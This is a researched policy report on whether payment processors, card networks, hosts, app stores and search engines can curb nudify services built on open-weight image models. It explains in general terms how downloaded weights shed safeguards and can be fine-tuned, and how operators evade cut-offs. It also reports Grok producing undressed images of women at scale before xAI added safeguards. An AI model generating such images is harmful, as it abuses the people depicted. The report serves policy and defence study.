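# Payment Processors, App Stores, Hosts and Search Engines as Controls on the Misuse of Open-Weight Generative Models

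## Open-weight models and the companies that harmful applications depend on

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers use them there. Others release open-weight models, which are trained models published as files that anyone can download, run and modify. Once a model is released this way, its developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them.

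Many harmful applications built on open-weight models are businesses that may need other companies to host their websites, process card payments, list their apps or include them in search results. A company that supplies such a service without running the application itself is an intermediary. If many harmful services depend on the same few intermediaries and could not easily replace them, those intermediaries are a chokepoint. The best evidence on whether such chokepoints exist comes from nudify services, which are websites, apps and bots that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. When the person in the photo is real and has not agreed, the result is synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII).

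### What a downloaded copy leaves behind

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. An image model's finished weights fill a file of several gigabytes. Anyone who has that file and the software to run it, which is usually free, has the whole model.

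When a developer runs the model for its customers, every request passes through the developer's servers, where software can refuse a prompt, scan the finished picture before the customer sees it, and flag the account for closure. These checks are not part of the weights, so a downloaded copy comes without them, or with a checking program that the new owner can delete. According to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity, nudify tools typically build on general-purpose open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, and no central provider restricts how people use those models. A developer can also try to limit what the model can produce, for instance by leaving nude pictures out of the training data, but anyone with the weights can then train the model further on the missing material.

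In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) found another mismatch, between the 2024 guidance on synthetic content from NIST, the US standards agency, and the way nudify sites work. The guidance's measures for adult imagery include blocking keywords and testing a model with hostile prompts. Both rely on written prompts, but customers of nudify sites often supply only a photo. The site operator, who would have to install any filter, is also the one selling the nude images.

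Companies that run their own models can also fail to prevent misuse. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photos on a large scale. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from late December to 11 January. xAI limited access on 9 January and added safeguards on 14 January. Users still made about 15,000 such requests in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. xAI could make these changes because it controlled the system, whereas nobody can make the equivalent change to every copy of an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion.

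Open weights also let people fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose. The result is a fine-tuned variant. The best-known method that needs little computing power, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If one layer of the model is a table *W* of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, LoRA trains two thin tables, *B* (1,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 1,000), and the adapted layer uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. This means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million, which takes less computing power and keeps the add-on file small enough to share easily.

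A handful of photographs is enough to make a LoRA that reproduces a particular person's face or body, and users trade these files on model-sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. People who lack the skill to make one can hire someone. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* covers 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Some offered to train a sexually explicit LoRA to order, a service that no earlier study had documented.

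### What a nudify service sells

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at the product, examining 20 nudify websites in July 2024. The researchers identified 24 sites from lists supplied by campaign groups and from "top nudifying apps" articles found through Google, but four went offline before the final round of data collection. On each remaining site they recorded what a new customer meets: the home page, sign-up process, features, prices, payment options and any way to delete an account. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their findings cover what the sites advertised, not how well the features worked.

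Eighteen of the 20 sites offered automated undressing. One swapped the subject's face onto another body, and one passed the photo to a human "expert" who did the work with AI tools. Nine could also place the subject in a sexual scene. Nineteen specialised in women. Ten of the sites stated that the user needed the subject's consent, three of them only in the terms of service, and none checked whether the user had it.

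The 19 automated services charged an average of $0.31 per image at their cheapest paid level, with prices from $0.06 to $1.00. The site with the human expert charged $20. Eight sites gave away a nude image but blurred or watermarked it so that the customer would pay for a clean one. ISD found a similar arrangement in early 2026, with one to five free images and then a charge of roughly $0.10 to $0.50 for each additional image.

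These prices partly explain why intermediaries matter here. A seller who earns $20 a picture can deal with customers one by one, but one who earns 31 cents a picture needs thousands of customers who can find the site, sign in and pay on their own. Other companies supply most of the systems that make this possible.

### From base model to paying customer

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, drew up the fullest list of the technologies involved. Working from more than a hundred studies, news reports, laws and technical documents, they arrived at 11 categories in five roles:

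- **Creation:** training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces through which people use the models
- **Distribution:** the channels where the pictures circulate
- **Proliferation and discovery:** communities of deepfake makers, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms, which include model-sharing sites, and "critical service providers" such as cloud and domain-name companies
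- **Monetisation:** payment processors

The map shows who takes part, but not how hard each participant would be to replace. It also has a gap near the beginning. Ding and colleagues knew of no study that connects nudify services to the models they run on, because the services do not disclose which model they use. Many of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined did mention building on open-source models. The chain below is therefore a composite, with better evidence for its later links.

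An operator starts by downloading a base model from a model-sharing site. The usual technique is probably inpainting, in which software masks part of a picture and the model fills the gap with whatever its training makes likely. The site can remove the model to prevent new downloads from that address, but existing copies still work.

A general-purpose model may do this job poorly, so the operator adds a variant fine-tuned on sexual images. Again, a model-sharing site can remove the file, and a freelance marketplace can ban the person who trains such files for hire. Some operators don't need their own model because they can buy access to another site's generator. Five of the 20 sites in the 2024 sample sold this access through an API, which lets another website send in photos and get nudes back under its own brand. Prices ranged from $20 to $299, with a mean of $92. A site that resells in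 this way depends mainly on another nudify service, and closing that service would cut off all its resellers at once.

Generating pictures for thousands of customers takes graphics processors, which most operators presumably rent. The cloud company can close an operator's account, and the operator then has to copy its files to another provider. This dependency is the least documented because a visitor's browser normally connects to the website, not to the machine that generates the picture.

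A website needs a domain name from a registrar, a server from a host and, in most cases, a content delivery network (CDN), which relays pages from machines close to the visitor and absorbs attacks. The registrar may be able to suspend the name, and the host can take the site offline. The CDN can stop carrying the traffic, which leaves the site slower and more exposed to attacks, though it may stay online. A phone app depends on Apple or Google, which can remove it from their stores. Other services run as bots inside the messaging app Telegram, which can delete them. ISD counted at least 36 such bots.

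Twelve of the 20 sites let customers sign in with a Google account, four with Discord, three with Apple and one with Twitter. Any of these companies can revoke a site's access to its sign-in system, but the site mainly loses a convenience, because it can ask for an email address and password instead. Four of the 20 sites let people start generating images without logging in.

Operators attract customers through search engines, advertising and paid referrals. A search engine can remove a page from its results (delisting) or rank it lower (demotion). When the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) examined ten nudify sites, a single Google search returned pages that listed and promoted such sites among the first results. An advertising platform can reject the ads and ban the advertiser, but Meta ran more than 25,000 ads for nudify services in 2025, according to *Meta is still running thousands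 of ads for AI nudifiers* by Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception. Eight of the 20 sites in the 2024 sample ran affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed their rates paid promoters between 25% and 50% of the revenue from new customers.

These companies can take only so much away from an established service. ISD reports that 25% of visits to the ten most visited sites came from unpaid search results and 52.5% were direct, which typically means that people typed the address or used a bookmark.

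Card payments pass through a processor and an acquirer, the bank that accepts them for the merchant and answers to the card network for that merchant. The processor, the acquirer or the card network can stop serving the merchant. Of the 20 sites, seven took credit cards, eight took PayPal and 17 took cryptocurrency, including five that took nothing else. Gibson and colleagues named payment processors as a possible chokepoint, along with model sources, affiliate marketing, API resale, sign-in providers and web hosts. They did not test any of these by cutting off a service.

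### How many services share the same suppliers

Companies can act as chokepoints only if many harmful applications depend on a few of them, and several researchers have tried to measure this concentration. The most cited attempt is an audit of 85 nudify websites, led by the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos and published by Indicator in July 2025. Lakatos and a colleague reviewed the sites by hand and added data from third-party services. Judging by the source code, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites (73%). Google's sign-in worked on 53 (62%).

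In late 2025, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gave figures for ten leading services from BuiltWith, a database of the technology behind websites. In March 2026, ISD identified 181 sites and ran an automated survey of their domain registrations, network addresses, security certificates and server responses.

| Count | Sites | Hosting or delivery | Google sign-in |
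|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues, July 2024 | 20 | no figure | 12 |
| Lakatos, July 2025 | 85 | Amazon or Cloudflare: 62 | 53 |
| Indicator, late 2025 | 10 | Cloudflare: 5 | 6 |
| ISD, March 2026 | 181 | Cloudflare: 104; Vercel (a web-hosting platform): 28 | no figure |

The share of sites with Google sign-in is nearly the same in the three counts that include it (60%, 62% and 60%). The samples vary a lot in size and selection and probably overlap, so the table cannot establish a trend. However, the concentration in the 2025 audit is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, given how similar the shares are.

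The 181 web addresses do not necessarily belong to 181 separate businesses. When ISD looked closely at 28 of the busier sites, it found at least 12 groups of domains with identical site icons, as well as groups that shared a network address or a contact email. An intermediary that removes one web address may leave the same operator with several others.

Numbers like these depend on source-code inspection, which means reading what a website sends to a browser. Researchers usually combine it with public records about the domain. The method works well for identifying which company delivers a page, which outside scripts the page loads and which sign-in buttons it displays. It works much less well for identifying where the site is stored. If Cloudflare relays the traffic, the visible network address belongs to Cloudflare, whichever company owns the server behind it. This is presumably why Lakatos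 wrote of "hosting or content delivery" together.

Payment processors are even harder to identify. ISD's survey detected Stripe, a card processor, 27 times, but 25 of those were mentions in the page content and only two came from a script. ISD warns that a logo or script does not confirm that the site is the processor's customer. When ISD looked more closely at the 28 sites, it found "pay by card" options that ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Automated scanning also missed some cryptocurrency payments, because several processors create a new wallet address for each sale.

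Some operators deliberately hide their services from automated checks. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika covering August 2025 to March 2026, describes advertised domains whose code contained instructions for "cloaking", which shows automated visitors a harmless page and human visitors the nudify service.

Correctly detecting a company's software on a website doesn't always show that the company provides a service it could withdraw. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reported on research by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale into 88 websites that host synthetic NCII (not the tools that make it). The researchers listed WordPress among five dominant providers. A WordPress spokesperson objected that WordPress is open-source software that anyone may install, and that the project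 has no control over independently hosted sites. Farid answered that WordPress.com, a related commercial service, does host websites. A trace of WordPress in a page's code doesn't alone show whether WordPress.com or another company hosts the site, and only the hosting company has an account it can close.

In response to the same study, Google said it could not investigate without the list of domains. Researchers in this field have reason to withhold names to avoid sending the sites more visitors, and Gibson and colleagues also withheld theirs. But a published count alone does not give an intermediary enough information to act. ISD says there is no suggestion that the infrastructure companies it names know that nudify services use them.

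### Why nudify services dominate the evidence

The scale of the trade is part of the reason. ISD's 181 sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023, Graphika found that 34 providers had 24 million unique visitors in a single month.

Visibility probably matters more. Earlier research on sexual deepfakes followed Reddit and a specialist forum where enthusiasts discussed and traded them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, traces how later work turned to model repositories and to commercial services that handle the whole process for people with no skill. A commercial service has a public price list, a login page and a payment button, all of which a researcher can record without making an image. Its advertising also makes its purpose plain. By contrast, someone who uses an open-weight language model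 to write fraudulent emails needs no storefront, and it may not be possible to tell from the emails which model produced them.

The same visibility skews the evidence. ISD found its sites through ordinary search queries, and Gibson and colleagues found theirs through campaigners' lists and articles on Google, so both samples consist of services that strangers can find and, in most cases, pay. Neither sample includes people who run a model on their own computers, as a community on 4chan does. A figure such as 62 out of 85 describes how much the commercial trade depends on large companies. None of these counts measures what share of all synthetic NCII comes from that trade.

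## When an intermediary can stop a harmful service

A nudify service that depends on a large company is vulnerable only if the company can recognise the service, is willing to drop it and would be hard to replace. Legal scholars studied this problem decades before generative AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit or chiefly profit from, but might have prevented. He called this gatekeeper liability when they could have disrupted the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A common example is an auditor, who can block a fraudulent share sale by declining to approve the company's accounts.

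### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman thought the law should impose such a duty only in some circumstances. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which amount to the following:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoers would prefer to use another supplier.
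- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, such as honest customers who find it harder to deal with a gatekeeper because of its screening. His conditions concern legal duties, but a company that acts voluntarily still has to detect the service and achieves little if the operator can switch to a competitor.

The case for enlisting intermediaries is mainly economic. Huang argues in a University of Chicago dissertation that fines do not deter people who cannot pay them, other penalties cost the state more to impose, and catching more offenders is also expensive. A company that already does business with the offender may spot the misconduct earlier and more cheaply than the state. MacCarthy (2010), writing about payment companies, reports a similar argument for the internet, where governments cannot easily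 find wrongdoers but intermediaries can. He quotes the legal scholars Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley, who call the intermediary the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which deals with corporate wrongdoing, is more sceptical of this reasoning. It argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the existing penalties on individuals and firms deters misconduct more cost-effectively than the alternatives. That is hard to establish. For nudify services, it would mean comparing the cost of screening by hosts and payment companies with the cost of finding and prosecuting the operators.

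### How nudify services fit the conditions

Synthetic NCII is a form of sexual abuse, and the people who sell it are hard to punish. ISD found that groups of connected operators use cross-jurisdictional arrangements that help them evade enforcement. Prosecuting customers individually would be impractical because the sites have tens of millions of visitors a month. Nudify apps have been sued, so direct enforcement isn't hopeless, but it leaves much for intermediaries to do.

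Intermediaries have mixed incentives to stop harmful services. A host may earn money from a nudify service and usually earns none from the person in the photo, but bad publicity gives it some reason to act. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, note that American courts and legislatures speculated from the beginning that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily. The nudify trade gives that idea little support. YouTube prohibits links to sexually explicit sites, yet ISD found that links on YouTube produced 1.82 million visits to the ten busiest nudify sites in three months.

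Huang counts an existing incentive in a gatekeeper's favour, because the state then spends less on disciplining it. This differs from the version that Zittrain quotes, but the two are compatible. A company with some reason to act needs less supervision than one with none, and a company that already has enough reason doesn't need a legal duty.

A liability rule may also create only a weak incentive. Huang argues that companies with a duty to block misconduct take less care when the authorities catch few offenders but punish them severely, because the companies' own failures then seldom come to light. Authorities probably catch few nudify operators, but journalists and researchers have partly made up for this by publicising which companies serve these operators.

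How easily an operator can switch suppliers varies widely. A website has many possible hosts and can do without a Google sign-in button. Payment services are harder to replace in principle, and the few banks that handled most card sales for spam advertisers made a good chokepoint. But if PayPal and every card company had simultaneously dropped all 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined, the 17 that took cryptocurrency could still have collected money. This count doesn't show how many customers could have paid that way, and many may not own any cryptocurrency.

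Competition between intermediaries can make the problem of switching worse. In Huang's account, wrongdoers shop around, so a bank that tightens its checks sends some of them to a less careful bank, which then has a reason to tighten its own. Both can end up spending more on screening than is worthwhile for society, because much of the benefit to each comes from diverting bad customers to the other. The number of accounts a company closes therefore doesn't measure how much harm it prevented.

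Nudify sites seem easy to detect because they usually advertise what they do. Kraakman distinguished between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client through a long relationship. A host that drops a site offering to undress women acts as a bouncer, and its staff can make that decision by looking at the home page.

General-purpose tools are harder for intermediaries to deal with. ISD's survey included image editors and clothes-changing tools that can produce sexual images of real people if they lack safeguards, but the fashion industry often uses clothes changers for ordinary work. To know how customers use such a tool, an intermediary would have to monitor their activity on it, and a bank or a CDN is poorly placed to do that.

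Companies can avoid the expense of investigation by dropping anyone who looks doubtful. Dogan, in *Internet Payment Blockades*, warns that payment companies may find this expedient. Huang gives the example of banks that left Caribbean countries to reduce their exposure to money-laundering penalties, and points out that neither the banks nor the customers they reject bear the full cost to society. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticises traditional accounts like Kraakman's for concentrating on the misconduct of the people a gatekeeper controls and paying little attention to their rights. A policy that cuts off nearly every nudify service can therefore still be a bad one if it also removes many lawful businesses.

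### A simple calculation

Some arithmetic helps to show how these conditions combine. Let *s* be the share of the harm that depends on the intermediary, *p* the share of that harm that the intermediary cuts off, and *d* the share of what it cuts off that resumes elsewhere. The reduction in total harm is:

*s* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose *s* = 0.6, *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.8. These inputs are invented, as are any others in this calculation without a cited source. Out of every 1,000 fake nudes, 600 depend on the intermediary, which blocks 420 of them. Customers get 336 of those from another service. The remaining 84 are never made, so the total falls by 8.4%, even though the intermediary acted against 70% of the harmful use of its service.

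If several companies act together against the same services, customers and operators have fewer alternatives. If this lowers *d* to 0.5, 210 of the 420 images reappear, for a reduction of 21%. If the first company instead kept acting alone but caught every harmful service, *p* would rise to 1, but the reduction would be only 12%. With displacement this high, making it harder to switch matters more than improving detection.

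There is some evidence about *s* for search engines. Unpaid search results supplied a quarter of visits to the ten busiest sites, so perfect delisting with no displacement would have removed about that share. The long-run effect could be larger, because some people who now use a bookmark probably first found the site through search. Visits are only a rough proxy for harm, however. The shares for different companies also overlap, since the same image may depend on a search engine, a host and a payment processor. Adding up the companies' separate reductions would count that image more than once.

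A cut-off may also be temporary. If a service returns 3 days after each cut-off and then runs for 30 days until the next one, it is offline for 3 days in every 33, or about 9% of the time. Cutting it off again after 10 days instead of 30 would raise that to 3 days in 13, or about 23%. Delaying each return to 9 days, with the 30-day run unchanged, would have the same effect. But the time offline overstates the reduction in harm if customers wait for the service to return or the operator has another website ready.

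### What the formulas leave out

Neither formula includes prices. An operator who loses a cheap supplier may have to pay more for a replacement, and may then charge customers more or offer fewer free images. Some customers will then buy less. A researcher who estimates *d* by counting how many sites come back will miss this effect, because a site can return with fewer sales.

The same is true of casual users, who might pay for a picture on impulse with a card but may not bother to open a cryptocurrency account. Gibson and colleagues found that four of the 17 sites taking cryptocurrency offered a 10–20% discount for using it. The reason may be that many customers prefer other payment methods, in which case those sites would lose some business if they could no longer take cards. But the discount might also reflect the fees or the risk of account closure that come with cards, so it doesn't show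 how many customers would leave.

But news of a cut-off can also increase use by telling people that the service exists. The Grok scandal shows why this effect is hard to measure. Requests to alter women's photos peaked at about the same time as media attention, and in ISD's monitoring sample, news coverage of synthetic NCII rose from 3,307 posts in December 2025 to 18,510 in January 2026. The coverage may have attracted users, but a surge in use would also have led to more coverage. If publicity brought in more new use than a cut-off removed, *d* would exceed 1 and the total harm would grow. With *s* and *p* as before, a *d* of 1.1 would increase total harm by 4.2%.

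The formulas also depend on an image doing the same harm wherever it ends up. Suppose each displaced image does *w* times as much harm as before, perhaps because nobody at the new location responds to victims' removal requests. The reduction becomes *s* × *p* × (1 − *d* × *w*). The benefit disappears at a *w* of 1.25 when *d* is 0.8, and at a *w* of 2 when *d* is 0.5.

There is evidence that people move to such places, but it does not support any particular value of *w*. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found links from public 4chan threads to more persistent and less visible spaces. After Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a specialist site that Ding and colleagues describe as both a place to view deepfakes and a forum for their makers.

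### Access, cost and capability

"Stopping" a service can mean several things. An intermediary can reduce access by closing one route to a service that still exists, as a search engine does when it delists a website. It can also make using or running the service require more money, time or skill, or carry more risk. Removing the capability, so that people can no longer make the images by any route, is much harder.

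Grok illustrates the difference between restricting access to a model and restricting what it can do. In January 2026, X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers. According to Ding and colleagues, journalists found that people who hadn't paid could still use the model through grok.com, the mobile app and other parts of X. The safeguards that xAI added a few days later addressed the model's capabilities instead.

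Such safeguards cannot reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and Zittrain describes a similar problem with music piracy. Napster, an early file-sharing service, kept a central directory of file names that it could screen, and could shut out individual users. Grokster's software created a network that didn't depend on the company's website. After the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005, the company closed, but its software still worked. Users could no longer send friends to Grokster.com for a copy, but they could find nearly identical programs elsewhere. A nudify website resembles Napster because its customers depend on a central service, while the open-weight model behind the website is more like Grokster's software.

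This difference matters less to a customer who could not run the model alone. Ding and Suresh report that there are more than 200 nudify services and that people without technical skills can use them to make an image within minutes. If all these services disappeared, such a customer would in practice be unable to make the images, at least until someone offered a replacement or explained how to make them without a service. The operators would lose income but keep their models.

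Zittrain identified companies that might be able to stop people from using a program they already have. Makers of operating systems and security software can send updates that disable other software on a user's computer, and a court could order them to do so. He argued against using this power, partly because a short-term panic could too easily lead to a lasting restriction on what people can run on their own computers.

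## Payment processors and card networks

Nudify services collect small payments from many strangers, and cards suit them because most online shoppers already have a card. But a card sale requires several companies to cooperate, and any of them may be able to block a merchant.

### How a card payment works

Visa and Mastercard run networks that connect customers' banks with merchants' banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, set out the steps of a sale in their study of how spam advertisers get paid. Suppose a customer buys $10 worth of image credits:

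1. The customer enters a card number on the checkout page. The first six digits identify the issuer, the bank that supplied the card.
2. The merchant sends the number and the price to its acquirer, often through a payment processor that does the technical work.
3. The acquirer uses the card network to ask the issuer for approval. The request identifies the acquirer and its country, and includes a code for the merchant's line of business.
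4. The issuer checks the customer's account and looks for signs of fraud. If it approves the sale, it reserves the $10 and the merchant gets a confirmation.
5. About a day later, the issuer transfers the money to the acquirer, which pays the merchant after deducting fees.

A merchant may have no direct contact with its acquirer. Companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Square can take payments for many merchants, and sales agents sign up merchants on behalf of banks. These arrangements make it easier for small businesses to accept cards, but they separate the acquirer from the merchants whose sales it is responsible for.

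Acquirers take on a risk with each merchant because customers can dispute a payment many months later, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquirer has to cover the refund. Many banks therefore refuse lines of business with frequent disputes or legal trouble, including pornography. Others accept them on worse terms. According to McCoy and colleagues, an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk merchant might pay 10% or more, plus up to $2 per transaction. The acquirer or processor also commonly holds back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A merchant with card sales of $100,000 a month would have $30,000 to $60,000 held back at any given time.

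A fee of $2 per transaction would make it impossible to sell single images at the usual price of well under a dollar. This may be one reason nudify sites sell credits in bundles, which start at about $10 in ISD's survey, or charge a monthly subscription.

### From a complaint to a closed account

A complaint about a merchant often starts with a test purchase. For example, an investigator working for a brand buys a counterfeit product and reports the sale to the card network. The network looks up which acquirer handled the sale and asks it to deal with the merchant. If the acquirer does nothing, the network can fine it.

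The network has no contract with the merchant and doesn't watch the acquirer recruit or check its customers. But the acquirer has agreed to the network's rules, and every sale carries the acquirer's identification number. Fines increase with repeated violations, and the network can ultimately stop a bank from offering merchant accounts. Few banks would risk their whole card business for the fees from one dubious merchant. The network can also change its requirements for acquirers. From June 2011, Visa required acquirers that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital, among other conditions.

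A merchant that loses its account can also lose the money the acquirer has held back. The acquirer can use that money to pay fines, and a merchant accused of a crime may lose all of it. Mastercard maintains a list, called MATCH, of merchants that acquirers have dropped, and acquirers check it before opening a new account. The list is less useful if a merchant returns under another name, and McCoy and colleagues describe middlemen who run several merchants' sales through shell companies' accounts.

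A new merchant account is much harder to get than a new web address. McCoy and colleagues estimate that a seller can replace a suspended domain in minutes for a few dollars, but that losing a bank can mean weeks of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars in forfeited holdbacks.

### Spam, test purchases and complaints

A card network can put pressure on acquirers more easily if only a few of them accept the merchants in question. A 2011 study by some of the same researchers measured this for drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software advertised in spam. The researchers visited the websites behind 98% of almost a billion links and traced the shops to 45 sales programmes. Each programme runs its shops, collects the money and pays independent advertisers a commission for sending customers.

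The team then placed 76 orders that banks approved, and identified 13 acquiring banks from the card issuer's records. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume rather than sales. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one registrar responsible for almost 40% of the advertised domains. But sellers could buy a new domain for about a dollar, whereas the researchers could find nobody willing to set up a merchant account in under five days. The team made further purchases over the next four months and found only one new bank.

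The 2011 study proposed that American issuers refuse certain kinds of sales made through these banks, as issuers already did with some online gambling. It didn't test whether that or any other cut-off would work. McCoy and colleagues were able to do so when brand owners began a series of complaints in November 2011. Over two years, the researchers attempted 676 purchases from 25 programmes that sold drugs and 15 that sold software. Of these, 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They compared these purchases with the dates of about 170 complaints.

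With few exceptions, a merchant account that drew a complaint stopped appearing in the purchases within 30 days. The researchers also recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use:

| Result of the next purchases | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
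| Payment through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No successful purchase | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints evidently made sellers change banks, but overall, purchases stopped working altogether only slightly more often with a complaint than without one. For software, the share of accounts where this happened was higher with a complaint (6 of 16) than without (8 of 44), while for drugs it was lower (4 of 32, compared with 26 of 141). The numbers are small, and a failed purchase doesn't prove that the seller had lost its bank, because some programmes had learned to recognise test buyers and turn them away.

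The campaigns themselves probably explain much of the difference. One large software manufacturer pursued every programme that sold its products and complained again whenever a programme opened a new account. Banks had little reason to accept a merchant that would soon bring another complaint. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. At least two were still open, but they had stopped selling the manufacturer's products, so it could no longer file this kind of complaint against them, which only a brand's owner could do.

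The drug trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less comprehensive. Its sellers adapted in several ways, some of which lost them customers. Fourteen programmes phoned buyers to confirm their orders, and a few asked for identity documents. After one programme introduced this requirement, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

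Sellers or their payment providers also misdescribed the business to the card network more often. In 2010, nearly 90% of the drug sales had the correct business code. Almost half had the wrong code over the last eight months of the study, and closer to 70% did in the final two months. Miscoding kept sales going, but many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out. Some sellers turned to money transfers, PayPal or Bitcoin, reportedly without much success.

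The purchases ended around July 2012, about eight months after the complaints began. The software campaign had a large effect over that period, but the study can't show how much of the trade later recovered.

### PayPal and attack-for-hire services

Booters are websites that flood a victim's internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Customers typically pay $10 to $300 a month for a subscription. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) worked with PayPal to cut off many of these services, as they describe in *Stress Testing the Booters*.

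Researchers monitored 60 booters (DDoS-for-hire services) for about six weeks in the spring of 2014 and recorded which PayPal accounts each one used. Their main analysis covered the 23 that could accept PayPal at least half the time. They then reported the accounts to PayPal, which investigated them, froze the money in those that broke its rules, and looked for more such accounts.

Before the reporting began, the booters were already replacing their PayPal accounts about every eight days on average. Afterward, an account lasted a little over three days. PayPal was unavailable 63% of the time, up from 20%, and seven of the 23 services closed. Some operators blamed the frozen funds, which they had needed to pay for servers.

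The sample may understate the number of closures because it included only booters that used PayPal at least once after the reporting began, which leaves out any that gave up immediately. But the study had no comparison group to show how many would have closed anyway. It also measured only the services' payments and survival, so it doesn't establish how many attacks the cut-off prevented.

Most surviving booters added Bitcoin or another way to pay. Some disguised the connection between their website and their PayPal account, and others asked customers to request payment instructions individually. Both tactics made investigations harder, but requiring individual requests also put off customers who wanted to buy automatically. Karami and colleagues concluded that such an intervention needs constant monitoring. They showed that PayPal could keep accounts under pressure while the reports continued,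 but not that the effect would last after the reports stopped.

Customer records from three booters give some idea of how much business a service might lose if it could take only cryptocurrency. Two accepted PayPal at least some of the time, and 15% and 23% of their registered users bought a subscription. The third, Lizard Stresser, accepted only Bitcoin, and 176 of its 12,935 users (1.4%) paid. Of its 225 support requests, 42 mentioned wanting to use PayPal.

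This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the payment method. Lizard Stresser's operators had recently attacked the Xbox and PlayStation networks, and the publicity may have led many people to register out of curiosity. The service's records also covered only two weeks. Even so, the support requests show that some people who wanted to buy an attack couldn't or wouldn't pay with Bitcoin.

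### Pornhub after the card networks withdrew

Pornhub had a large lawful business to protect, unlike a booter or a seller of pirated software. In 2020, the site was accused of profiting from videos of child sexual abuse. That December, it announced that only verified users could upload videos. Visa and Mastercard cut off its card payments two days later, and four days after that, Pornhub suspended the existing videos from unverified users. Public criticism had therefore produced the first major change before the cut-off, and the loss of card payments may have contributed to the second.

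MacDonald (2023), in *The Algorithmic Moderation of Sexual Expression*, examined the card networks' rules for adult sites and how Pornhub responded. In 2021, Mastercard required these sites to review all content before publication and to have systems for monitoring livestreams in real time, and it recommended automated tools for this work. Visa told merchants to guard against anything that might damage its brand. Neither network specified which tools were good enough.

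MacDonald found that Pornhub used eight automated systems, seven of them from outside suppliers. Some compared uploads with known abuse material, while others tried to recognise previously unreported material. She judged that they exceeded the card networks' requirements, yet Pornhub had still not regained card payments in 2023. In her view, the networks were responding more to pornography's reputation than to the amount of harm on the site.

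As evidence, she points out that the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material received 9,029 reports about Pornhub in 2021, compared with about 22 million for Facebook, which faced no such cut-off. This evidence is weaker than it seems because Facebook has far more users, the number of reports depends partly on how hard a company looks for the material, and the figures are for the year after Pornhub suspended so many videos.

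If MacDonald is right that compliance didn't restore access, other companies may be less willing to make expensive changes after a cut-off. The threat of a cut-off should work better on a company that still has its card payments and knows what it must do to keep them. A general-purpose image editor can comply by blocking sexual images and still have a product to sell, whereas a site that sells only fake nudes would have to close. The same pressure can affect lawful products, as it did in 2025 when the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid adult games.

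### How nudify services get paid

Estimates of the nudify trade's revenue are rough. Ding and colleagues cite a figure of about $36 million from the Indicator audit of 85 websites. Lakatos and his co-author believed this figure was the first estimate of the sites' overall turnover. If the 85 sites earned all of it in one year, they averaged about $35,000 a month each.

An average nudify site's revenue is closer to that of the larger of the booters that accepted PayPal, which earned an estimated $25,000 a month, than to that of the illicit drug businesses with monthly revenue in the millions. Karami and colleagues put the cost of a dedicated high-risk card account at $25,000 to $50,000, which was too much for the booters they studied. An average nudify site might be able to afford one, but many smaller sites probably couldn't.

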